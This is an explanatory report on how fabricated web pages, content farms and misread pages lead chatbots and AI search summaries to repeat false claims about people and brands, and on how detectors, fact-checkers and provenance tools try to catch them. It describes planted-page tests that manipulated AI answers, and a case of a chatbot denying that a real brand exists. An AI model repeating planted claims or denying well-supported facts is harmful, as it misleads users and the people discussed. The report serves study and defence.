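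The Medium article was the most effective of the three. It debunked some obvious lies in the other accounts and added new ones. Five of the eight products relied on it over the company's own page. These products did not reject all the sources, even though the sources contradicted each other. Grok's answer called Nova City and Seattle false locations and gave Portland as the correct one. The stories about Micky Dolenz also contradict each other, and a chatbot might likewise pick the one that seems best researched.

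Detail also seemed to help the false accounts. They offered numbers such as 634 units in 2023, while the official page stated that the company did not publish production figures. Because the official page gave no competing figure, the comparison partly measures whether a product will give any available figure rather than none.

Claude repeated none of the false claims because it never used the website or the official page and kept answering that the brand did not exist. It would presumably have said the same about a real new company. Claude may also have avoided repeating the hot dog ranking because it did not find the page containing it.

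Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking how often AI products mention a brand. The article recommends these tools, so the company benefits if readers find the results alarming. Makosiewicz also judged the answers himself, all 56 questions concerned one brand, and developers have since replaced the models he tested.

The testers planted the false pages themselves, chose subjects on which little else existed, and wrote or commissioned questions to fit, so none of these tests used a random sample of false pages. Failed attempts are also less likely to get published. Notopoulos's failed attempt became known mainly because it followed a famous success. The tests show that one page can be enough to get a false claim into an answer, but they don't measure what share of a content farm's stories do so.

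### Errors without a planted page

Some false answers come from pages whose authors never tried to deceive anyone. The SCP Foundation is a collaborative horror-fiction project whose writers describe invented creatures and objects in the style of research files. In *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real*, Harrison Dupré found at least 20 cases in which AI Overviews presented these inventions as fact. One overview described a severed human head that crawls across the seabed like a crab, named the dead man, and referred readers to the "official" document.

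The project's website prominently states that its entries are fiction. The errors occurred anyway, perhaps because the software passes on extracts from a page, and an extract can omit a notice that appears elsewhere on the site. A small-print satire label on a content farm would offer no more protection. A code such as SCP-565 is another data void, because almost every page that mentions it is part of the fiction or was written by its fans.

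Harrison Dupré does not give the total number of searches, so the 20 cases don't yield an error rate. Most people who search for these codes probably know the stories and want the plot, so an answer that presents the fiction as fact is less harmful than a false report about a musician. The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) reports that when another publication repeated the searches, some answers labeled the creatures as fictional.

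Companies also publish misleading pages to sell products. Germain told Pierre-Louis about a study of searches for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a list in which a company had ranked itself first. He also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the company behind it had put online. Unlike the owner of a content farm, these companies may gain directly when a chatbot repeats their claims.

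Full Fact recorded a false answer about a named person that is closer to the drummer's case. It asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concern about Khan's policies. It linked to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks. Full Fact does not identify the publishers or how they earn money, so it is unclear whether the articles came from content farms.

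The source in Kayser-Bril's case was a content farm, but the false claim that ChatGPT repeated came from a stolen byline, not an invented story. A chatbot can therefore pick up a falsehood about someone from a page about something else.

### How often chatbots reject false claims

The answer about King Charles came from a trial that Full Fact began in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, and they asked again after publication. In five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after.

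Full Fact doesn't report how many questions its staff asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. About four in five of the 33 earlier errors concerned pictures or videos, such as an AI-generated image of a damaged Ryanair window that most of the models called real. Judging an image is a different task from judging a written story. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its programming interface rather than the ChatGPT website, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google objected that some of the models were out of date, and said its Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

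Fact checks help once someone has written them. In the second round of questions, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself after the fact check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model also corrected themselves about a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models did not. Grok dropped an invented quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

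For NPR's test, its reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to choose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions and compared their answers with search engine results.

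The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that met only some of these conditions as muddled and those that met none as complete failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph.

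A search engine failed completely if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, although they too debunked the stories most of the time overall. Google's summaries did best and Bing's did worst, failing to debunk the story more than half of the time when a summary appeared. The same false page can therefore mislead users of one product but not another.

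These results are encouraging, but the stories were easier to check than one about a private person. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15, and each had spread on both websites and social media. NPR also cites a working paper by the researcher Morgan Wack and colleagues, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, as they are in the drummer's case.

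An earlier NewsGuard audit had worse results. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ten leading chatbots returned false claims in response to news questions 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In the Miami Herald, Oppenheimer reports rates that seem to come from the same audit, ranging from 10% for Claude to 57% for a chatbot named Pi, with Gemini at 17% and ChatGPT at 40%. Comparing the 35% with NPR's results doesn't establish that chatbots improved, because the two tests used different sets of chatbots and different scoring.

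### Google's rules on AI answers

On May 15, 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition of spam that opens its spam policies. According to Search Engine Land, the earlier definition covered techniques that deceive users or push content up the search rankings. A site that breaks the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

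The change came three months after Germain's test but added no new rules (PPC Land, 2026). Google says the wording only clarifies what it already enforced (Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*).

The new wording fits Germain's page better than it fits a content farm, whose owner isn't trying to manipulate an AI answer. The policy's 2024 rule against mass-produced pages and its ban on buying expired domains to manipulate rankings are more relevant, and could cover many hoax networks, including ones like AutoBait. But these rules concern how and why someone publishes, not whether a story is true. They don't apply to horror fiction, and a single invented article about the drummer on an established site might not break them either.

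Google also generally assumes that a new page is as good as the other pages on its domain. This assumption is reasonable for most websites, but it helps anyone who buys a respected publication and fills it with invented stories.

Companies have changed individual answers after complaints. Microsoft's search engine no longer shows an AI summary for the questions that NPR reported as failures, and Google told NPR that some of its responses had already changed. Google also told the BBC it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing where there are data voids. That would help far more people than correcting individual answers, since most people affected have no reporter to complain for them.

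### Can the operator just block the site?

When a retrieval error comes from a single page on a single site, an operator can easily fix it by excluding the site.

But somebody has to notice the error first. The festival organizer may read only the answer, believe it and book another drummer without saying why. Even if the drummer finds out, they have to contact several operators, because one operator's block does not apply to the others. Finding the sites in advance would avoid this delay but requires a reliable way to detect content farms.

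Ray deleted her fake article after people told her they had seen its claims in news feeds and on sites that copy other sites' content. Blocking her website would not have removed those copies. The "Perspectives" update had at least two sources by the time she noticed it, so a rule that requires two sources before a chatbot repeats a claim would also have failed, unless the software could tell that one source had copied the other.

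Some hosts are also too useful to block. The most effective lies about Xarumei were on Medium, and others were on Reddit, where millions of people publish ordinary material. An operator could exclude an individual false page, but would have to find it first and might have to repeat the process when another appeared.

Blocking the false page also leaves the data void in place. The next search may bring up a copy, or the model may guess, as Copilot did about the paperweights. It is safer for the chatbot to tell the organizer that it found no reliable information about an arrest. But if an operator applied this policy too broadly, the chatbot would refuse to acknowledge anything that few websites mention, as Claude did in the Xarumei test.

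The drummer could supply some of the missing information by publishing a dated statement that names the concert and denies the arrest, which is roughly what Makosiewicz advises companies to do. In his own test, however, only the two versions of ChatGPT followed the official denials, while five other products followed the fake investigation.

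## Detecting fabricated pages before they are used

A chatbot's operator can block a content farm in advance only if somebody has found it. On March 12, 2026, NewsGuard and Pangram Labs, which makes an AI-text detector, launched a service that continuously searches for such sites. Advertisers can use its list to keep their ads off the sites, and AI companies could use it to keep the pages out of training data and search results.

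### How the NewsGuard and Pangram detector works

Pangram's software scans a whole domain and scores it by how much of the text appears to be machine-written. It then alerts NewsGuard's analysts, who look for human bylines, a disclosure of AI use and other context, according to Trend Hunter's *NewsGuard Partners With Pangram to Launch AI Content Farm Tool* (2026). The analysts also remove false alarms.

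NewsGuard (2026) calls a site an AI content farm if Pangram's software finds that AI produced a substantial portion of the content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would have to assume that people wrote the articles. For NewsGuard's public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues) also requires strong evidence that nobody does much editing, such as chatbot error messages left in the articles.

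None of these conditions concerns accuracy, so analysts can list a site without finding a false statement on it, and a site of hoaxes written by a person doesn't qualify. Still, NewsGuard reports that the listed sites are often the source of false claims. In October 2025, for example, one of them falsely reported that Coca-Cola, which doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to cancel its sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at halftime.

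The tracker listed 3,006 sites in 16 languages on March 17, 2026. NewsGuard had linked 358 of them, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, so those sites exist to spread propaganda rather than earn advertising money. Many of the others are funded by advertising, but NewsGuard gives no exact number.

NewsGuard reported that the total had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Later figures suggest slower growth. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) gives NewsGuard's count as 3,749 in July, 743 more than four months earlier, or fewer than 200 a month. That count may have been some weeks old, and NewsGuard may have dropped sites that closed. Some of the earlier growth probably reflects better searching, because NewsGuard did not yet have the new system in November 2024, when *Watch Out* (O’Connor, 2024) put the total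 at 1,121.

Human review is also often too slow for retrieval, because a chatbot can repeat a new page within a day, while analysts update their list of sites over days or weeks. The list could help more with training, because developers usually assemble a corpus months after the crawl and can remove sites that analysts identified in the meantime.

### Independent tests of Pangram

NewsGuard and Pangram both earn money from the service, so their claims about its accuracy need outside confirmation. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the combined system, but several researchers have tested Pangram's software.

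Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that it flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. An earlier benchmark of detectors by Jabarian and Imas, summarized in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), ranked Pangram first and found it the only one tested that could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

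The detector Pangram's ability to catch AI text varies widely with the model that wrote it. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models rewrite scientific abstracts and sent 400 rewrites per version to Pangram. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. The newest models were not consistently the hardest to catch. Pangram has since retired the version of the detector they tested, so the exact rates may have changed.

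Smaller tests produced perfect scores. He and Govindan found that Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages in their test, half old web pages and half blog posts from an AI website builder. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, also got a perfect score on 200 human and 200 AI texts. Zero false alarms on 200 human texts is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%.

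The results may differ because of the kind of text tested. The website builder generated posts from short descriptions, whereas Nakajima and Mizuno's models condensed a real abstract into key points and then expanded them. Content farms often paraphrase other people's journalism, which is closer to Nakajima and Mizuno's harder test. But their articles are about celebrities and crime, so scientific abstracts are a poor model for them.

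Scanning a whole domain can reveal a content farm even when the detector misses most of its pages. If a content farm has 500 articles and the detector recognizes only 20% of them, it will flag about 100. On a human-written site of the same size, with one false alarm per 5,000 articles, it will usually flag none. Analysts can then easily tell the two sites apart, provided they treat 20% as a substantial portion. He and Govindan measured a similar benefit with the open detector Binoculars. When they used 15 pages per site instead of one, the share of machine-written sites they missed fell from 15.2% to 1.5%.

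Binoculars is cheap, but it misses text from newer models. After the website builder Wix changed its software in September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 new test sites. Their method missed all of them with Binoculars and caught all of them with Pangram. They estimate that checking 100,000 sites costs about $300 with Binoculars and more than $100,000 with Pangram. At the price they paid per page for Pangram, scanning the 9.67 billion web documents left in Dolma 3 after deduplication would cost more than $700 million. A developer would presumably negotiate a discount or check only a few pages per site.

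### Why another list has 15,000 sites

The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has a much longer list than NewsGuard's. Jordaan reports that it contains more than 15,000 French-language news sites that use generative AI, plus about 1,500 in English and several hundred in other languages.

Manach looks mainly at who is behind a site: whether its journalists exist, how many articles each one publishes and at what hours, which company takes legal responsibility, and which other domains have the same owner or advertising account. He once saw a single byline on 500 articles in one day, including several versions of the same story. He doesn't use AI-text detectors because he thinks they make too many mistakes.

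His definition is also wider because it covers sites that translate or paraphrase real reporting, whether or not they invent anything. According to Press Gazette, some of the publishers earn their money by selling links that raise other sites in search rankings. Such a site may need few readers. NewsGuard's definition excludes sites that disclose their use of AI, and the tracker also includes only sites that lack human oversight.

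Counting domains exaggerates the number of people involved. Fewer than 300 publishers launched more than 75% of the sites, an average of at least 37 each. Some run more than 100, and Jordaan mentions networks of more than 10,000. A network of that size would make up about two-thirds of Manach's French total if he counted every site in it, but another journalist could count it as one content farm.

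Neither total shows how many people read the sites. The 250 of these sites recommended most by Google Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, reached 23 million people in France in April 2026. A short list of popular sites could therefore protect many readers and advertisers. It would protect a training corpus less well, because a crawler can also collect pages that nobody reads.

### Authorship is a poor stand-in for truth

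A developer might skip the lists and remove all machine-written text. This would catch many fabricated pages, but even if the developer could detect machine-written text perfectly, most of the pages removed would not be fabricated.

As an illustration, take a corpus of 1,000,000 pages, of which AI wrote 240,000. That is close to Visokay and colleagues' estimate for Common Crawl. Suppose also that 10,000 of the pages are fabricated and that AI wrote 9,000 of those. These two numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. A perfect AI-text detector removes 240,000 pages and catches 9,000 fabricated ones:

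9,000 / 240,000 = 3.75%

The filter also removes 231,000 pages that are not fabricated, about 26 for every hoax it removes. It leaves in the 1,000 hoaxes that people wrote. The share of fabricated pages falls from 1% to about 0.13%, but the corpus loses nearly a quarter of its text.

Real detectors make errors. The next table uses Pangram's best and worst results from Nakajima and Mizuno, and Open Pangram's error rates on English text (28% missed, 4.5% false alarms):

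| Detector | Pages removed | Human-written pages removed | Fabricated pages removed | Fabricated share of removals | Fabricated pages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 240,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 3.75% | 1,000 |
| Pangram, missing 6.5% | 224,552 | 152 | 8,415 | 3.75% | 1,585 |
| Pangram, missing 79.8% | 48,632 | 152 | 1,818 | 3.74% | 8,182 |
| Open Pangram | 207,000 | 34,200 | 6,525 | 3.15% | 3,475 |

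How often Pangram misses AI pages greatly affects how many hoaxes remain, but hardly changes the fabricated share of the pages it removes. The calculation assumes that a detector misses true and false AI pages equally often. Under that assumption, better AI detection cannot raise the share above 3.75%. Raising it further would require information about something other than authorship.

NewsGuard's list should do better than the table suggests, because its analysts look for sites that pose as news outlets and wouldn't include, for example, a pizza restaurant with an AI-edited menu. No one seems to have measured what share of the pages on listed sites is false, so it's unknown how much better the list would do.

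### Domains, links and copies

A site's reputation is the most obvious additional signal, but content farms can get one by taking over an existing name. AutoBait's operators registered lapsed domains, and Brown Brothers Media bought established publications. Of the 2,470 mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan identified in Bing's search results, 68% had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. About a third of these older sites had previously been almost unused or appeared abandoned. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Many of the other older sites seem to have switched to AI text without a long break.

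A developer could partly solve this problem by dating each reputation score, so that a good rating from 2019 applied only to pages from around that time. But somebody would have to notice when a site changed hands, and a new owner may keep the old name, design and even bylines.

A site's age is no more reliable. A rule against new domains would exclude most of the Cambodia-linked network, but it would also exclude every newspaper that opened this year, and it would miss the 68% of machine-written sites in Bing's results that are older than ChatGPT or nearly as old.

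Inbound links are a somewhat better signal, since machine-written text is more common on sites with few of them. But a lapsed domain can keep its old links, and a hoax on Medium benefits from the millions of links to Medium. Site owners can also buy links. He and Govindan found 32 nearly identical sites that had no advertisements but linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links.

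Once investigators have found one bad site, a shared advertising account can lead them to others. He and Govindan traced 18 sites with more than 290,000 posts to a single AdSense account. Each site attributed every article to one invented author. However, a shared account can't identify the first site in a network, and honest companies also run several sites from one account. Among sites that weren't mostly machine-written, 8.8% shared an AdSense account with another site, compared with 17.3% of mostly machine-written sites.

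Repetition can make a false story look true. NewsGuard describes an AI content farm that falsely claimed two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and then large American social media accounts did. A program that counts sources would rate the story as more credible each time, although every source depends on the same invention. Manach has also seen human journalists repeat stories that AI sites had made up, so even a newspaper article by a human reporter may not be independent confirmation.

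The claim-checking program in *GauntletScore* (2026) avoids this error by counting evidence from the same origin only once. This works only when the program can identify the origin, which is much harder if a content farm paraphrases another site's story without naming it.

### Checking the claim itself

Automated fact-checking tries to judge directly whether a claim is true. A typical system searches for evidence and decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Results from 2025 and 2026 show that such systems work well when someone has already found the answer, but much less well when they have to find it themselves.

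DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. They used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, to measure how well the models reproduced PolitiFact's ratings. The maximum score is 1. Without web search, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help the Gemini models.

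When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best score rose to 0.90. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the models mainly had to find the right verdict in the prompt and repeat it. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably search better. But most of the claims had been on PolitiFact's website for years, and the researchers did not test new ones.

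Systems also make mistakes when they have the right document. *GauntletScore* reports scoring 79.51, level with the best published system, on LLM-AggreFact, a public test in which a program checks a claim against a supplied document. But the document may be false. A program that compares a chatbot's answer with the fabricated article would correctly find that the article supports the claim about the arrest.

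Finding the evidence is harder still. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model classified 65.0% of real-world claims correctly when given small collections of relevant evidence. When the system had to search full collections of sources, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points across the study's three sets of claims. More elaborate search procedures did not recover the loss.

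Some of the errors came from the system's safeguards. For one false claim about Labor Day, the model found the right sentence and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but entered the verdict "supported". A program that checks verdicts for consistency detected the mismatch and changed the answer to "not enough information", which was also wrong. On the real-world claims, such rules lowered accuracy by six points.

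A fact-checking system's performance on one subject is a poor guide to its performance on another. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and systems on four sets of claims. The one that did best on expert-written scientific claims had a macro F1 score of 0.70 on them, but only 0.31 on social media posts about climate. On those posts, models trained to judge only the claim's wording did better than systems that consulted evidence. The wording-only models may have learned what false climate posts usually sound like, which would be little help with a plausible but false report of an arrest. When the researchers replaced the evidence the systems had found with the correct evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points.

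There may be no correct evidence to find about the drummer. Human fact-checkers mostly examine claims that have spread widely or could do serious harm (*Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, 2026), so they are unlikely to have covered this one. The knowledge graph that Alber and colleagues used to catch medical errors has no equivalent for musicians' police records. By contrast, a program could refute the Coca-Cola story by checking a list of Super Bowl sponsors.

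The right verdict on the arrest would therefore be "not enough information", but systems are especially bad at giving that verdict when they should. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in a 2025 competition on real-world claims, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

Even if a system always recognized missing evidence, its developer would have to choose between keeping hoaxes and deleting true reports. On the day of publication, a program that searches for a second source may find none for either a hoax about an obscure person or a genuine scoop. Removing every page whose claims nobody can check would delete the hoax, but also the only report of a real arrest and much of the reporting in small local newspapers.

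### Who loses pages

Over-removal would affect some publishers more than others. Visokay and colleagues estimate that even with a perfect detector, a ban on machine-written text would remove a much larger share of pages from the least-linked sites than from the best-linked ones. In a study by He and Govindan, the mostly machine-written sites included those of many plumbers, restoration services and behavioral health clinics, as well as businesses in the United Arab Emirates, Pakistan and the Philippines. These sites may well have accurate opening hours and prices that appear nowhere else.

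Filters that remove AI-generated text could also remove accurate articles from small newspapers. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. A newspaper with two reporters may use a chatbot to turn accurate notes from a council meeting into an article. Whether a filter removed that article could depend on which detector it used. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested 500 articles that Pangram had labeled as AI-generated with a competing detector, GPTZero, which labeled 108 of them human. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was right.

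The rate of false alarms also depends on the cutoff. Pangram can label a text "mixed" as well as human or AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and reports a much higher rate of false alarms when "mixed" counts as AI. A developer who wants to catch every trace of machine writing will therefore discard more human writing.

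Publishers outside the English-speaking world face a different risk, because detectors are less reliable on pages with no English. A perfect detector would remove fewer of these pages, since machine-written text is less common on them. Open Pangram's rate of false alarms was about six times as high on pages that mixed English with another language as on English pages. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 describes AI translations as outside the detector's scope. A community newspaper that reports in Tagalog and publishes machine translations in English could run into both problems.

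NewsGuard's conditions offer some protection against wrongful listing, because a site that clearly discloses its use of AI stays off the list and an analyst reviews each case. But the list feeds into the platforms where advertisers buy space, so a newspaper listed by mistake could lose income as well as its place in a training corpus. A developer could reduce the harm by giving doubtful pages less weight instead of deleting them, and by letting publishers appeal.

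Removing too many pages could make the original problem worse for the drummer. Suppose a dozen genuine pages mention the drummer and one fabricated page reports the arrest. Four of the genuine pages are concert listings and reviews that small venues and newspapers edited with AI, while the hoaxer wrote the fabricated page without AI. A perfect AI-text detector would remove those four and keep the fabricated page, raising its share of the pages about the drummer from 1 in 13 to 1 in 9.

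## Finding out where a model's false claim about a person came from

A chatbot's false claim about a person may not come from a false web page. On July 18, 2025, the humor columnist Dave Barry searched Google for his own name and clicked a suggested question, "What happened to Dave Barry?" Google's AI Overview answered that he had died on November 20, 2024. According to PPC Land, the answer included Barry's photograph and correctly mentioned his Pulitzer Prize. Content farms often publish death hoaxes about celebrities, so it would have been reasonable to suspect that the claim came from one.

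### Two men named Dave Barry

Barry reported the error, and the overview got worse. It still declared him dead, but now described the career of a political activist from Dorchester, a neighborhood of Boston. The first answer had given cancer as the cause of death, according to TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?*

There was such an activist, also named Dave Barry. His local newspaper, the Dorchester Reporter, reported in a tribute titled *In Memoriam* that he died "last Nov. 20" after a long fight with cancer. PPC Land puts his death in 2016. A program that treated the tribute as new in July 2025 would take "last Nov. 20" to mean November 20, 2024, the date in the false answer.

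The matching day, illness and occupation make a mix-up very likely, although only Google could confirm that its software used this tribute. If it did, the software produced a false claim from an accurate page.

Google's software had made a similar mistake a year earlier. Fortune (2024) reports that an AI Overview listed Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, as a 2005 graduate of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The source was a university page about alumni who share presidents' names.

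A model's false claim about a person is weak evidence that fabricated text has reached the model, because it may instead have confused two people or invented the claim. A few tests can help tell these causes apart, and the easiest require only a chatbot and a browser.

### Asking with search off and on

An investigator can start by asking the same question in new conversations, several times with web search off and several times with it on.

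| Search off | Search on | Likely explanation | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claim | False claim | The software found a false page or misread a true one | Which page, and whether it is false |
| False claim | No false claim | The model learned or invented the claim, and search corrected it | Whether any training text contained the claim |
| False claim | False claim | Training, retrieval or both | Whether both answers have the same cause |
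| No false claim | No false claim | The first answer was unusual, or the web or the product has changed | Whether another wording would bring the claim back |

An investigator can't test an AI Overview without search, because Google builds it from search results. They could ask a Gemini model without search, but it might not be the model that writes the overviews.

Asking other products the same question can give a rough comparison. TidBITS asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and You.com about Barry, and all five answered correctly. This suggests that the problem lay in AI Overviews, but Barry had already published an account of the mistake, which the other products could have found.

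### Reading the cited pages

If the claim appears only with search on, the next step is to read every page the answer cites. A cited page may make the false claim, or it may accurately describe someone else, as the tribute did.

Sometimes the cited page doesn't mention the claim. PC Gamer describes AI Overviews that falsely listed two cats, Boomba and Franken, as the novelist Chuck Wendig's pets and cited his blog, where neither name had ever appeared. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes another case, in which people who searched Google for the nonemergency police line in Salem, Oregon, got the phone number of the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's husband. His number was nowhere else on the internet, so Mitchell concluded that Google's AI had made up the answer.

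Even if a page contains the claim, it may not have caused the answer, since the model could have learned the claim in training. The investigator can check by turning search off and asking the question with and without the page pasted into the prompt. If the model makes the claim only when the page is there, the page is enough to cause the error. It's best to save copies of the page and the original answer first, because either may change.

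### Changing the wording and repeating the question

A commenter on the TidBITS article pointed out that the question "What happened to Dave Barry?" implies that the person asking doesn't know whether Barry is still alive or working. "Who is Dave Barry?" is more neutral. A third version could identify him as the humor columnist from the Miami Herald. If the false claim disappears with that version, it is more likely that the model had confused him with another Dave Barry.

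One answer is not enough. The overview reported Barry alive on July 19, dead on July 20 and alive again on July 21. Suppose a chatbot makes a false claim in 20% of its answers. The chance of missing the claim in five independent tries is

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

and in 20 tries it is about 1%.

Whether the details stay the same across answers is also a clue. If a model repeatedly says that police arrested a jazz drummer after the same concert for the same $40,000 fraud, it probably learned the story from a source. If the crime changes from one answer to the next, the model more likely made it up. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a model can make the same wrong guess every time, and it can learn a claim without reliably reproducing the details. A model may also answer direct questions correctly but still use the false claim in other tasks.

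### Searching the training text

If the claim appears with search off, the investigator can look for it in public training corpora. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool, available on a public website, that counts how often an exact phrase occurs in a very large collection of text and retrieves the documents that contain it.

A match shows that the claim was in that corpus, but not that a particular company trained on the corpus or kept that page. If there is no match, the claim may still be there, worded differently. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that also allows for substituted, added and missing words, which should help find stories that content farms have paraphrased.

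For the Olmo models, whose training data is public, a tool can start from the model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that compares an answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training text. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text, keeping only the longest version of each match.
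2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, which tend to be long and contain rare words. For a 458-token answer, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match.
4. It merges overlapping matches and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the question and answer.

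The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds because the system uses an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. Looking up a phrase is then much like looking up a word in a dictionary.

A match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat it as proof. The same phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model may have learned the claim from a paraphrase that the tool can't find. A matching document may also be true. For example, a search for "Dave Barry died" could turn up the tribute to the activist.

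The software developer Simon Willison tried the tool on a false claim about himself, and it didn't find the source. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a short biography of himself. It wrongly called him a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. None of the documents he saw in the tool's results had anything to do with him. One matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" but was about somebody else. The model may have invented both jobs, but the tool can't establish that, because it would miss a false biography with different wording.

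Small changes can hide a source even when most of the text is the same. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than the comparison method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared. Rewriting a news story would have a similar effect.

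### Comparing models from before and after the page

Suppose the story about the drummer first appeared in March 2026. The investigator can turn search off and ask two models about it, one whose training data ends before that date and one whose training data ends later.

If the earlier model already makes the claim, the page can't be the original cause. The page may even have got the claim from a model, since a content farm's AI tool could have invented the arrest and the earlier model could have made the same mistake independently. This is the most informative result, but it depends on accurate dates. An archive shows only when it first saved a page, which may be long after publication, and developers sometimes add newer text in later stages of training.

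If only the later model makes the claim, the page is a plausible cause. But the two models probably also differ in size, training data and chat training. Repeating the comparison with several developers' models and asking about another musician would help.

If neither model makes the claim, the page may have been filtered out or appeared too rarely for the later model to learn it. Giving that model the article's opening sentence, as DFRLab did with Russian propaganda, could show that it memorized the text.

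### Estimating a document's influence

The most direct test would be to train the same model again without the page and see whether the claim disappears. That is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

influence(d, a) ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

g(d) is the direction in which training on document d moves the model's weights, and g(a) is the direction that would raise the probability of answer a. H describes the curvature of the training error as the weights change. The score is high when the two directions are similar after adjusting for this curvature.

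H is too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on small models. They removed the sentences that supported certain facts, retrained the models and focused on the facts the models no longer got right. An accurate method should rank the removed sentences highly for those facts.

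The methods did poorly, with at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioning both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. With one method, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia test mentioned only one part. Given the claim about the drummer's arrest, such a method might return concert reviews instead of the fabricated story.

The retraining also showed how hard it is to trace a fact to particular sentences. Removing the supporting sentences only lowered accuracy on Wikipedia facts from 20.5% to 17.3%. The models chose from lists of possible answers, so they could get some right by guessing or by using related facts.

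A false claim is harder to trace when many documents repeat it, as when a content farm publishes 50 versions of a story. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts and measured how many of the documents behind each fact attribution methods could find. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, one leading method's success rate fell from about 90% to below 10%, and another's from 70% to 45%.

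Ordinary word search did well throughout because the invented facts had distinctive names. Yu and colleagues also improved several influence methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, partly by scoring only the most relevant words in each document. These methods may become more useful, but for now, searching for the drummer's name takes less computation and is probably more reliable.

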